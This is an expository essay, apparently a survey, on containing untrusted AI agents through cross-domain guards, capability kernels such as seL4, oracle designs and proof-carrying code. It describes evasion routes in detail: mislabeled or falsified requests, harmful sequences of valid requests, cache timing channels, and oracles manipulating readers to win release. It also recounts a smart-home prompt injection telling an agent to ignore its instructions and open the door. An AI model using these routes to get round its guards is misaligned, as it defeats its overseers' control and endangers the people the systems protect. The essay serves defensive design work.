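Raise the Bar, a set of requirements from an office of the National Security Agency (NSA), covers the design, testing and use of guards in the United States. Green Hills Software, a supplier of secure operating systems, dates the first version to 2018, and Adam reports that the office updates the requirements every year to address new threats. *Birds of a Feather*, a Sandia National Laboratories presentation (Bachicha, 2022), quotes the office's intention that they apply to every cross-domain solution that protects the government's classified information or that companies sell for export.

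Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* summarises the main principles of a secure design: transfers should be one-way, no message should be able to bypass the filters, and developers should build each filter independently so that one programming error can't defeat them all. An overseer of an untrusted AI would want the same from a gate. If two filters share a library for reading text, for example, a flaw in the library may let the same bad message past both.

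This assurance is expensive. Adam estimates that a new guard takes at least two to five years to build and costs millions of dollars. He recommends buying an existing one, which may need only new rules or message definitions, or paying to modify one. A certified laboratory has to retest a guard after it is modified. An approved guard also needs testing at the site where it will operate, regular patches and a fresh accreditation every year. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* announcement mentions months of laboratory assessment for one guard.

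The Australian rules require gateways to be tested at least every six months and to have a security assessment at least every 24 months. The Australian Signals Directorate expects a guard to cost much more to run than other systems of similar size, partly because it needs security-cleared staff and specialist administrators. Adam gives no figures for staffing or for how long each message waits. The wait depends on the checks. Software can compare a few fields in a fraction of a second, but a document that needs a person's approval may wait over a weekend.

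Guards also limit what users can send. Under the Australian rules, a gateway must block files that it can't inspect and quarantine suspicious ones until someone has reviewed them. It must also decrypt encrypted files for inspection, so a sender who won't allow that can't use the gateway.

This burden matters for AI because an agent's tasks change much more often than a navy's message formats. If the water company wanted to add "repair control script" to the job list, it would have to define the request, write rules for it and test them. It could reasonably do this once a year, but not every day. An ordinary company doesn't need to follow Raise the Bar and could test a new job code in days, but it would then have less evidence that the guard works.

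### Valid messages with a harmful purpose

The Australian Signals Directorate's list of threats to guards includes malicious insiders, administrators who make mistakes and attackers who interfere with the guard during manufacture. A guard's defences against these people are mostly designed to block malicious code and prevent leaks of secrets. They depend on knowing in advance what a legitimate message looks like, and they leave much of the judgment about whether its contents are true or wise to the people who send and receive it.

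A guard can confirm that a message's classification field is set to "unclassified", but if the sender sets that field, a dishonest sender can mislabel the message. Military organisations reduce this risk by vetting staff, requiring a second person's approval and punishing those who break the rules. An untrusted AI may not have had comparable vetting, and the threat of prison doesn't deter it. The overseer should therefore have the guard work out the label from the content or attach a fixed label to everything the AI sends.

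Checks of meaning have a similar weakness if they rely on the AI's own claims. Suppose the water plant's guard allows the relief valve to open only when the pressure is high, and the agent fills in the pressure on the request form. A hijacked agent can enter any number, so the guard needs a reading from a sensor that the agent can't influence.

Even accurate, well-formed requests can serve a harmful purpose. Imagine that thieves plan to enter the plant on Friday night and have hidden an instruction in the shift notes. The agent asks for inspections of two pumps at the far end of the site, both of which are due for inspection. Each request passes every check, but together they send the only two fitters away from the gate the thieves intend to use. To prevent this, someone would have to think beforehand of giving the guard a rule about where fitters must be at night.

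Guards can catch some harmful patterns without analyzing what the messages mean. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a guard monitor the volume, size and timing of traffic, and alert on or block traffic that exceeds set thresholds. An agent that suddenly requested 50 inspections would trigger such a rule, but one that spread the requests over a month might not.

Transform-and-verify fits AI better than the rest of the analogy, because its designers never trusted the transformer. The water company could use a language model as the transformer, letting it read the shift notes and turn "pump 14 is making that noise again" into a request to inspect pump 14. A simple program would then verify that the request contained a permitted job code and a real pump number. If a sentence planted in the notes hijacked the model, it could still send only permitted requests.

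But the verifier can't check whether the model chose the right pump. The NCSC's pattern has the same gap, since a hijacked transformer could replace a document's text with different text in a valid format. That risk may be acceptable to a military importer whose main fear is malicious code, but a valid but wrong request may be the main danger for the overseer of an AI.

A comments box would have the same problem. Language-theoretic security shows how to stop a comment from taking over the program that reads it, but not from persuading the fitter to ignore the pressure gauge.

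A military guard also has the advantage that its owners keep the secret network physically separate, so messages have no other approved route out. An AI agent usually runs on a computer that it shares with other programs, files and network services, so the operating system has to stop the agent from bypassing the guard.

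## Capability operating systems that leave a program no other way out

Most operating systems base a program's permissions on the account it runs under. If an engineer at the water company starts a program, it can usually open every file the engineer can open, even if its only job is to convert pressure readings between units. An AI agent running under the same account would have the same access. The company could remove permissions one at a time, but any it overlooked might give the agent a way round the guard.

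In a capability operating system, a program starts with no access and can use only what another program gives it. Each thing it is given comes as a capability, an unforgeable token that names an object and permits its use. The object may be a file, a piece of memory, a network connection or another program. The water company could give its agent three capabilities: one to read the sensors, one to read the shift notes and one to send messages to the gate. The agent couldn't operate the relief valve directly, because it would have no capability for the valve and no other way to refer to it.

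The kernel, the core of the operating system, makes the tokens unforgeable by keeping them in memory that programs can't touch. A program refers to a capability by its position in the program's own list, as in "send this message to item 3". If the agent tries item 9 and its list has only three items, nothing happens. File names don't provide this protection because anyone can type one.

This helps with complete mediation, because an inspector can start from a list of three items instead of searching for everything the agent might reach. The inspector also has to check what the agent could obtain through those items, because programs can pass capabilities to each other in messages. If a gate sent the agent a capability for the valve by mistake, the agent could bypass the gate.

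### The confused deputy

Account permissions can cause trouble even when no program is malicious. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. Customers could also choose a file to receive debugging output, and one customer chose BILL, the file in SYSX that held the billing records. The customer didn't have permission to change BILL, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

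Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted on behalf of both Tymshare and the customer and had no way to tell the operating system whose authority it was using. It was supposed to write statistics with Tymshare's authority and debugging output with the customer's, but the operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, which it did.

The obvious repairs didn't work well. Having the compiler refuse every file in SYSX would have blocked people who had legitimate reasons to send output there. Refusing BILL by name would not have protected the directory's other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs turned out to need more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions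 for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer would give it one for the debugging file. The customer couldn't give it a capability for BILL without having one. The compiler wouldn't need to check any file names, because the capability that identified a file would also be its permission to write there. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a software blog, gives Hardy's summary of the approach, which is to keep designation and authority together.

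### From KeyKOS to Capsicum

In 1975, Tymshare began developing KeyKOS, an operating system built entirely on capabilities, so that customers who distrusted one another could share a machine. KeyKOS was running commercial applications by 1983. In *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, Bomberger, Hardy and colleagues call capabilities "keys" and state the basic rule that if A has no key for B, A cannot communicate with B.

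KeyKOS also had a way to identify senders, which the 1997 Network Pump lacked. Each key contains an eight-bit field that the program issuing the key can set. The recipient of a message can read the field, so the gate could give up to 256 agents differently marked keys and identify which agent sent each request.

A KeyKOS program can use an operation called "fork" to send a message without waiting for a reply, but the channel is not quite one-way because the kernel doesn't store messages in transit. If the recipient is busy, the send has to wait, so a hostile recipient could leak information through its delays, as with plain acknowledgements. Bomberger and colleagues note that an intermediate program can store the messages, but its storage can fill up, like the Pump's buffer.

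Jonathan Shapiro, one of Bomberger's co-authors, later developed EROS, which brought the KeyKOS design to ordinary PCs in the 1990s. In 2000 he and Sam Weber published a proof that a mathematical model of EROS could confine programs, but the proof did not cover EROS's code. seL4, a later system from Australia, combined capabilities with proofs about its code.

Capsicum, which researchers at Cambridge University and Google presented in 2010, added capabilities to FreeBSD, an existing version of Unix. A program starts normally, opens what it needs and then enters "capability mode". From then on it can't open files by their full names or make new network connections. It can use only the file descriptors it already holds or that other programs send it. A file descriptor is the number a Unix program uses to refer to an open file, and the kernel controls what each number means. The UT Austin lecture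 slides *The Confused Deputy* solve Hardy's problem with ordinary file descriptors, by having a launcher with limited permissions open the debugging file and pass its descriptor to the compiler.

Capsicum is easier to adopt than KeyKOS or seL4 because existing programs need only modest changes. But its trusted computing base includes the whole FreeBSD kernel, which has millions of lines of code, while seL4 has about 10,000.

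### How KeyKOS built confined programs

KeyKOS included a practical answer to Lampson's confinement problem. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) explains it using the example of a company with a secret algorithm and a customer with secret data, who each want to keep their secret from the other.

The company puts its program, along with any keys the program will need, into a "factory", a trusted component that produces running copies of a program. It then seals the factory. According to Hardy's patent, *Computer security system* (1986), sealing a factory leaves its builder with only one special type of key to it. The company can give customers a key for requesting copies, but it can't change the program inside.

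Before running the program, the customer uses its own factory to check which keys the copies will hold. Some keys are harmless, including those that permit only reading. Any other key to something outside counts as a "hole", because data might escape through it. For example, if the company had included a key to its own storage, the program could save the customer's data there, so the check would fail. If the program passes, the factory builds a copy in storage that the customer provides.

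A program could use a read-only key to fetch a stronger key from the place it is reading. KeyKOS prevents this with "sense" keys, which weaken every key that a program fetches through them.

KeyKOS stores keys separately from data, so the factory can check a program's keys without reading its code. This is a considerable advantage with AI, because nobody can yet predict everything a language model will do by examining its billions of numerical weights. The water company could buy an agent from an outside supplier and accept it only if its sole hole was the key for the gate. If the supplier wanted a second hole for collecting usage statistics, the company would see it and could refuse.

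The company could give the agent a key to a small intermediary program that forwards messages to the gate, then destroy the intermediary if the agent needs to be cut off. Rajunas and colleagues warn that this isn't reliable if the two sides can exchange keys through the intermediary, because they could use those keys to set up a direct connection. The intermediary should therefore forward only data.

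### What the seL4 proofs establish

All of this depends on the kernel, since a bug there could let a program forge a capability or write into another program's memory. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the processor. Its developers wrote mathematical proofs about its code and had a computer check every step. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the original correctness proof was about 480,000 lines long. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11 more.

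That first proof establishes functional correctness, meaning that the C code behaves only as a formal specification allows. It rules out common programming errors such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The developers then proved that a kernel meeting the specification enforces security. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains that no component can ever gain more authority than the system's access policy predicts. The developers also proved integrity, meaning that a component can't modify anything the policy doesn't allow it to.

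They give the example of a component A whose only authority over others is the right to send messages to a component B. A can change only its own state, B's message buffer and the part of B's state that records whether B is running or waiting. If the water plant's agent could only send messages to the gate, it would be in A's position. The proof would hold for any program in that position, including a language model under an attacker's control.

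A further proof, on information flow, shows that a component can't learn anything about another component unless the policy permits it, but this proof requires a stricter configuration than the integrity proof does. For some processors, the developers also proved that the compiled program matches the C code, which removes the compiler from the trusted computing base.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains to be trusted. The hardware has to work correctly. So do about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. The proofs also assume that no device misuses direct memory access, a feature that lets hardware such as a network card read and write memory without going through the processor. That assumption matters for AI because the chips that run large models normally use direct memory access. Additional hardware can restrict which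 memory a device may touch, but the overseer then has to trust that hardware and its settings. It may be simpler to run the model on a separate machine and use seL4 for the gate.

The configuration can also be wrong. A system of moderate size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one misplaced capability could create an unintended route, just as a forgotten cable can bypass a data diode. seL4's developers built a tool that generates the configuration from a diagram of components and connections, along with a proof that the configuration matches the diagram. An inspector can then check the diagram, as long as the system's structure doesn't change while it runs.

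None of these proofs shows that the gate itself is correct. If the gate misreads a malformed message, an attacker may take it over and use its capability for the executor, even though the kernel is still enforcing the policy exactly as written.

### Timing channels and time protection

seL4's information-flow proof covers hidden storage inside the kernel but leaves out timing channels. Many of these arise because programs share a cache, a small, fast memory where the processor keeps recently used data. Suppose two programs take turns on a processor. To send a 1, the first fills the cache with its own data, and to send a 0, it leaves the cache alone. The second program then measures how long it takes to read its own data. If the reading is slow, the first program must have pushed that data out of the cache.

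With turns of one millisecond, the two programs could send one bit every two milliseconds, or 500 bits a second. At that rate, an agent could leak as much in six seconds as the water plant's job codes can carry in a day. The agent could do this without a capability for the other program, as long as both took turns on the same processor.

Rajunas and colleagues acknowledged similar channels in KeyKOS. A program could time its access to a shared page of memory to detect whether another program had recently used the page. They suggested closing these channels by giving programs a simulated clock. But a program without access to a real clock can sometimes make its own, for example by running a second thread that counts continuously.

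Time protection, which researchers working on seL4 developed in the late 2010s, removes the differences in speed instead of hiding the clock. When the processor switches programs, the kernel clears the small caches and other records of recent activity. It gives each program a separate part of the larger caches. Clearing a cache takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data, so the kernel also makes every switch last the same time. If clearing takes between 5 and 50 microseconds, each switch must take at least 50. With one-millisecond turns, that would use about 5% of the processor's time.

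The method depends on the processor letting the kernel clear everything a program could leave behind, which some processors don't allow. It also doesn't stop programs on different cores from signalling by competing for access to main memory.

The proofs are also incomplete. Liang (2025) works on one of the missing steps in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*. The existing proof shows that the C code behaves in the same way as a simpler model. But two programs can produce the same results while using different memory addresses, and the addresses determine what ends up in the cache. Verifying time protection therefore requires a proof that the C code stays within the right part of memory.

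For a water company with one agent and a few secrets, separate machines would avoid most of this difficulty. The gate would still have to release requests on a fixed schedule to hide their timing.

### The HACMS helicopter

The best practical test of seL4's isolation came from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. One of its vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. It has a flight computer that controls the aircraft and a mission computer that communicates with the ground and manages a camera.

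Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that, at the start, a red team of professional security testers compromised the original software within an hour. The attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer's software on seL4. They put the camera software and its Linux operating system in one partition and the critical software in others. The camera partition had no direct route to the flight computer. It could send data to the component that managed the mission, and that component checked the data.

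The red team had six weeks to attack the new version, with full access to the source code and design documents, but failed to break in remotely. DARPA also gave the team root access to the camera partition, so it could run any code there. Fisher and colleagues report that the team could disrupt the camera software but couldn't get out of the partition or interfere with the aircraft's operation. The worst it could do to the rest of the system was send false camera data.

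In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked it. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

The root-access test is especially relevant to an untrusted AI because the attacker began inside the system and could do anything except leave its partition. An AI that had turned against its operators would start from a similar position. However, the testers had no physical access to the hardware, and six weeks of failed attempts by one team is weaker evidence than a proof.

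The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), praised the results but found that vulnerabilities remained in the programme's vehicles. One aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in, because the formal specification didn't match what its designers wanted. The testers could also make a ground vehicle hit obstacles, because its software had a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. Some users of the verification tools believed they were getting stronger guarantees than the tools provided. DARPA's *HACMS* case study doesn't mention these problems. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) described a form of attack that threatens drones protected only by the HACMS approach.

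The programme also assumed that authorised users could give any command, even one that destroyed the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues reasoned that the designers of a military aircraft shouldn't decide in advance what its operators may do with it. They added that there was no straightforward defence against an attacker who took over an authorised user's identity. At the water plant, the agent is an authorised user of the gate. HACMS provides good evidence that isolation can keep the agent away from the valve controls, but it didn't test whether an authorised user's requests were wise.

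### Asynchronous messages and promise pipelining

When a system is divided into confined parts, the parts have to exchange messages, which takes time. The delay is tiny within one machine. Fisher and colleagues give 227 processor cycles for a one-way message in seL4, or about a quarter of a microsecond on a one-gigahertz processor. Between distant machines, a message and its reply may take hundreds of milliseconds, so a program that waits for every reply can become very slow.

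The programming language E, which Mark Miller and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, lets programs avoid much of that waiting. E extends capabilities across networks, so a program can send a message to an object on another machine only if it has a reference to that object. The program continues as soon as it sends the message. It gets back a promise, a placeholder that will later stand for the result or report an error.

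With promise pipelining, the program can also send messages to the promise before the result exists. E passes these messages to the machine that will produce the result, and that machine handles them as soon as it can.

Suppose the water plant's agent could order parts through a distant server, with a round trip of 200 milliseconds. It needs to make five calls:

1. Find pump 14.
2. Get the filter that fits that pump.
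3. Get the supplier of that filter.
4. Open an order with that supplier.
5. Submit that order.

Each of the five calls depends on the one before. If the agent waits for each reply, the calls take 5 × 200 = 1,000 milliseconds. With pipelining, it sends all five at once, asking for "the filter that fits the result of call 1" and so on. The server works through the chain locally, and the final reply arrives after about 200 milliseconds plus processing time. This works because the agent can refer to earlier results without knowing what they are. The estimate assumes that all the objects are on the same server, since forwarding calls to a supplier's computer would add delays.

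The same idea can work over a strictly one-way channel. If the agent chooses the labels for its placeholders, it can send the whole chain of calls through a data diode without ever learning who supplies the filter. But if pump 14 doesn't exist, all five calls will fail, and the agent won't find out.

Pipelining could also shorten human review. If a person took ten minutes to approve each call, approving five would take 50 minutes, while a reviewer who saw the whole chain might approve it in little more than ten. But the reviewer would be approving an order before the server had looked up the supplier's name, so the gate would have to check the name later, perhaps against a list of approved suppliers, and log it.

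Pipelining doesn't help when the AI has to read a result before choosing its next step. For example, the agent may need to check when a fitter last changed the filter before deciding whether to order a new one or request an inspection. Waiting for the date adds a network round trip. If the agent must stop to read results at *d* points in the chain, the network delay is about (*d* + 1) × 200 milliseconds. One stop makes it 400 milliseconds, and a stop after each of the first four calls brings it back to 1,000.

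The agent could avoid a stop by sending a rule along with the calls, such as "order a filter if the old one has been in for two years". The gate can check such a rule if it comes from a short fixed list. But if the agent is allowed to write its own rules, it is sending programs, and the gate can't reliably predict what every program will do.

Pipelining is only a partial answer to the objection about latency, because much of an agent's work is reading something and then deciding what to do next. In this example, it would also save less than a second, and a language model may take longer than that to write its next request. The wait for approval is likely to matter more.

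### AI agents with limited capabilities

Several recent proposals apply these ideas to AI agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model to a hostile process that may make any request of an operating system, and argues that every interface the model can reach must withstand such requests. A 2026 blog post by the security company Semgrep, *Security Like It's 1977*, predicts that AI agents will create confused deputies on a huge scale and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

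*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem in a simulated smart home. The owner asked an agent to read messages that guests had left, and one guest had written that the agent should ignore its instructions and open the front door. The agent had the right to open the door, although the guest did not. The attack often worked even against a model specially trained to resist prompt injection.

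SEAgent attaches security labels to agents and tools and enforces fixed rules about how they may interact. It doesn't use capabilities. In the researchers' tests, it reduced the attack success rate to 0% without noticeably reducing the number of tasks the agents completed. But the researchers assumed that agents exceed their privileges only when outside input prompts them to, so the tests provide little evidence about how well SEAgent would work against an AI with harmful aims of its own.

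Capabilities alone wouldn't have protected the smart home if the agent had held one for the front door. Hardy's compiler becomes safe with capabilities because its code fixes which capability it uses for each job. A language model chooses after reading everything in its context, so a guest's message can influence the choice. It is safer to give the agent that reads guests' messages no capability for the door. At the water plant, one agent could read the shift notes and request only inspections, while another read only the sensors and could request the relief valve. Each would lack the other's information, so both might do their jobs less well.

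Somebody also has to decide which capabilities each task requires. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to post a comment saying that the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else on the site. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different access. Wiping the agent's memory between the tasks would be safe but would lose useful context. If the agent keeps its memory, text that a stranger wrote on the page may influence how it uses its new access. This difficulty doesn't arise at the water plant because the agent there needs the same three capabilities every day.

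An agent can misuse even perfectly chosen capabilities. The GitLab agent could write something false or insulting in the comment box. The water plant's agent could request a flush at the worst moment, or send the fitters to where they won't run into the thieves. seL4's integrity proof would still hold in each case, because the agent would be using only its authorized access.

The company can reduce the damage by making the capabilities weaker. It could route the agent's valve requests to the executor through an intermediary that allows one flush a day, and only below a certain pressure. The agent could still flush on the wrong day. To rule that out, the company would have to stop it from requesting any physical work and let it only answer questions from the staff.

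## AI systems that may only answer questions or return proofs

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines oracles as a way to use a system more intelligent than people without first solving the general problem of how to give it safe goals. It concludes that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. The water company could turn its agent into an oracle by removing the job codes and letting staff ask it questions, such as which pump is most likely to fail this week.

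The staff would then decide what to do, but they ask because they intend to act on the answer. If the agent names pump 14, a fitter goes there, much as if the agent had filed a request. A hijacked agent could still help the thieves by naming a pump at the far end of the site. If it can answer in free text, it can also add a persuasive reason to go there tonight.

### Why an oracle might manipulate its readers

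Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) present a simple model of this problem in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and can escape only through its answers. It chooses one output from a list, and at least one output would eventually lead people to release it. Release brings the highest possible reward, so a system that maximises reward will choose that output whatever the question was. The output could be a bribe, a threat or a helpful answer with a subtle side effect. They mention informal experiments in which a person playing the oracle tried to persuade another person to release it, and succeeded surprisingly often. Informal games can't establish a success rate, but a system more capable than the human players might succeed more often.

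An oracle may also have a reason to manipulate people without wanting to escape. If it is rewarded for accurate predictions, it can do well by making predictions that come true because people believe them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks usually want a prediction that turns out false because somebody acted on it. Suppose a pipe has a 30% chance of bursting if nobody repairs it and a 1% chance if somebody does. If the oracle answers "30%", the staff repair the pipe and the chance drops to 1%, but if it answers "1%", they leave the pipe alone and the chance stays at 30%.

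### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After the oracle answers, a random device hides the answer with some small probability, an event they call an erasure. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before the staff see the answer. If there is an erasure, the staff never see the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and sets the reward.

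The reward has to make honesty the best policy. Let *F* be the quantity in question and *o* the oracle's answer. One suitable reward is −(*F* − *o*)², which penalises the square of the error. The expected penalty is

E[(*F* − *o*)²] = Var(*F*) + (E[*F*] − *o*)².

The oracle can't affect the variance of *F* when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by making the second term zero. It does this by answering with the expected value of *F*. Only erasures count, so this is the expected value in a world where nobody sees the answer. For the pipe, the oracle would answer 30%, which is what the staff need to know.

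Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When they published a prediction, the company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted one. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. An oracle scored on published predictions would do best to predict 10.5, because publishing that figure would make it come true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error fell to zero when its predictions were erased but not when they were published, as the design intends. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that a counterfactual oracle has no incentive to influence the actual state of the world, because that state has no effect on its reward.

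The erasures have to be real, so if one answer in 100 is erased, the company sometimes loses a warning about a pipe that then bursts. The oracle also learns only from erased answers, so it would need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model that the system plans with. The staff would then see every answer, but the overseer would have to trust that model.

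The oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody still tests the treatment when the oracle's answer is erased. The automatic scorer must be impossible to manipulate. After an erasure, the staff also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

The most doubtful assumption is that the system pursues its reward. An untrusted AI may have learned some other aim in training. The reward would then give it little reason to be honest, because the staff read its answer 99 times in 100, and in those cases the reward is zero whatever it wrote.

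### The low-bandwidth oracle

The low-bandwidth oracle depends less on the system's goals. Its designers write a list of permitted answers and leave out any that might lead to the system's release. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate that length, which also depends on the reader. For example, even a "yes" can be dangerous if the staff have agreed to open a relief valve when they see it.

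People read every answer from this oracle, so its predictions can still be self-fulfilling. If it names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy that share and make it rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it. One such question is "Which pump has the most worn bearing today?", since answering it doesn't change the bearings. "Which pump will fail first?" is unsuitable because a fitter will service the pump the oracle names, and a different one will fail first.

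An oracle that can only choose from a short list of answers can still handle fairly subtle questions if people can judge the result later. To identify the most promising of several research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice and another chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

The designers also have to prevent safe answers from combining into a dangerous one. Suppose they consider any 5-bit message safe, but the question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people can verify the first half and give the reward for it before they ask for the second. For the same reason, a single oracle must optimize only for the reward for its next answer. This again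 requires an assumption about the oracle's goals, though a weaker one than the counterfactual oracle needs.

### Influence through the reader

Neither design stops an oracle from acting on the world through its readers. An answer that changed nobody's behaviour would be useless, so the objection that an oracle is really an agent acting through people is partly correct. The reply is that influence is harmful mainly when the system can choose its answers for their effects. The counterfactual oracle gets no reward for doing so, and the low-bandwidth oracle can choose only among effects that its designers have already considered.

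The reply is more convincing for the low-bandwidth oracle, because an overseer can read a list of answers but can't yet read a model's aims. But a list rules out most of what people want from a very capable system, such as a new design or a repaired program. For some of these tasks, the overseer can instead accept an answer of any length if it comes with a formal proof that a simple program can check. The overseer then doesn't have to judge whether the answer is persuasive.

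### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists worked out this arrangement for ordinary software in the 1990s. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed a way for an operating system's kernel to run untrusted programs at full speed. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and anyone who submits a program must attach a formal proof that the program obeys it. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the program without further checks.

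The kernel first works through the program's instructions and computes a logical formula that, if true, guarantees that no instruction will break the policy. The attached proof has to establish that formula. In one of the paper's examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A program may read both words of its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag isn't zero. Suppose a program reads the tag, stops if it is zero and otherwise writes to the data word. The formula requires the tag to be readable and the data word to be writable if the tag isn't zero, which follows directly from the policy. If the programmer leaves out the test, the formula requires the data word to be writable whatever the tag is, which doesn't follow from the policy, so the programmer can't supply a valid proof.

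Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), explains that the recipient of a program has to trust only the checker and the soundness of its own policy. Tampering with the program or the proof usually makes the check fail, and if the check still passes, the altered program is also safe. A digital signature gives a weaker guarantee because it shows only who wrote the program, and even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously.

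Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than those made safe by other methods. They produced the proofs for their filters automatically but considered producing proofs one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

AI systems that write proofs well could remove much of that obstacle. At the water plant, the agent could repair the faulty control script and attach a proof that the new version never opens the relief valve above a certain pressure. The gate would only have to check the proof, rather than predict what the script will do, and it would reject any script without one.

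### Two AI proofs from November 2026

Mathematicians now rely on the same division of labour. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. In November 2026 it accepted AI proofs that settled two well-known conjectures.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between its two most distant corners. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that the diameter never exceeds the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube has 6 faces and 3 dimensions, so its limit is 3, which is also its diameter. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter was only about 5% over the limit, so mathematicians asked whether the diameter is always at most some polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions.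 Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration that tried to settle the question. OpenAI released an AI-written disproof on 24 November. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) attributes it to an unnamed internal model.

In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts wrote that she hadn't looked at the proof but believed the result because it had a Lean certificate. She couldn't have checked the counterexample by examining it. According to an AI model she consulted, the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, too many for anyone to write down the position of even one corner.

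The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values stay between 0 and 1. It is that if such a polynomial varies noticeably, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it, however many bits there are. It follows that a quantum computer can't, in most cases, answer a yes-or-no question about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) accepted the proof before he understood it, citing the Lean certificate and the fact that human experts had already gone through the proof.

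Neither Huiberts nor Aaronson had to consider whether the model was honest. A model trying to deceive them would have faced the same checker.

### What an accepted proof leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they intended. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about another of OpenAI's results. PSI's explanation of its theorem shows how easily a term can be given two meanings. It first describes a bit's influence as the average change in the polynomial when the bit flips, and later as the average of the squared change. In PSI's example, 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃, flipping the first bit changes the value by 0.2 half the time and otherwise not at all. Its influence is 0.1 by the first definition and 0.02 by the second. The choice is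 harmless here because each version of the conjecture implies the other with a different exponent.

A script with a valid proof might still do harm if the policy it was proved to follow is misstated. Suppose a water plant's policy forbids opening the relief valve when the pressure reading is above 800. The engineers meant kilopascals, but the sensor reports in bar and never shows more than 10. The rule then forbids nothing, so a script that opens the valve at any pressure can be proved to comply. The formal specification of one HACMS aircraft had a similar flaw. People should therefore write the statement to be proved themselves, or at least check it line by line if the AI wrote it.

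The formal statement may also cover less than the claims published with it. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, while the papers also claim that infinitely many exist. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the company's earlier results, marks those with Lean proofs and quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

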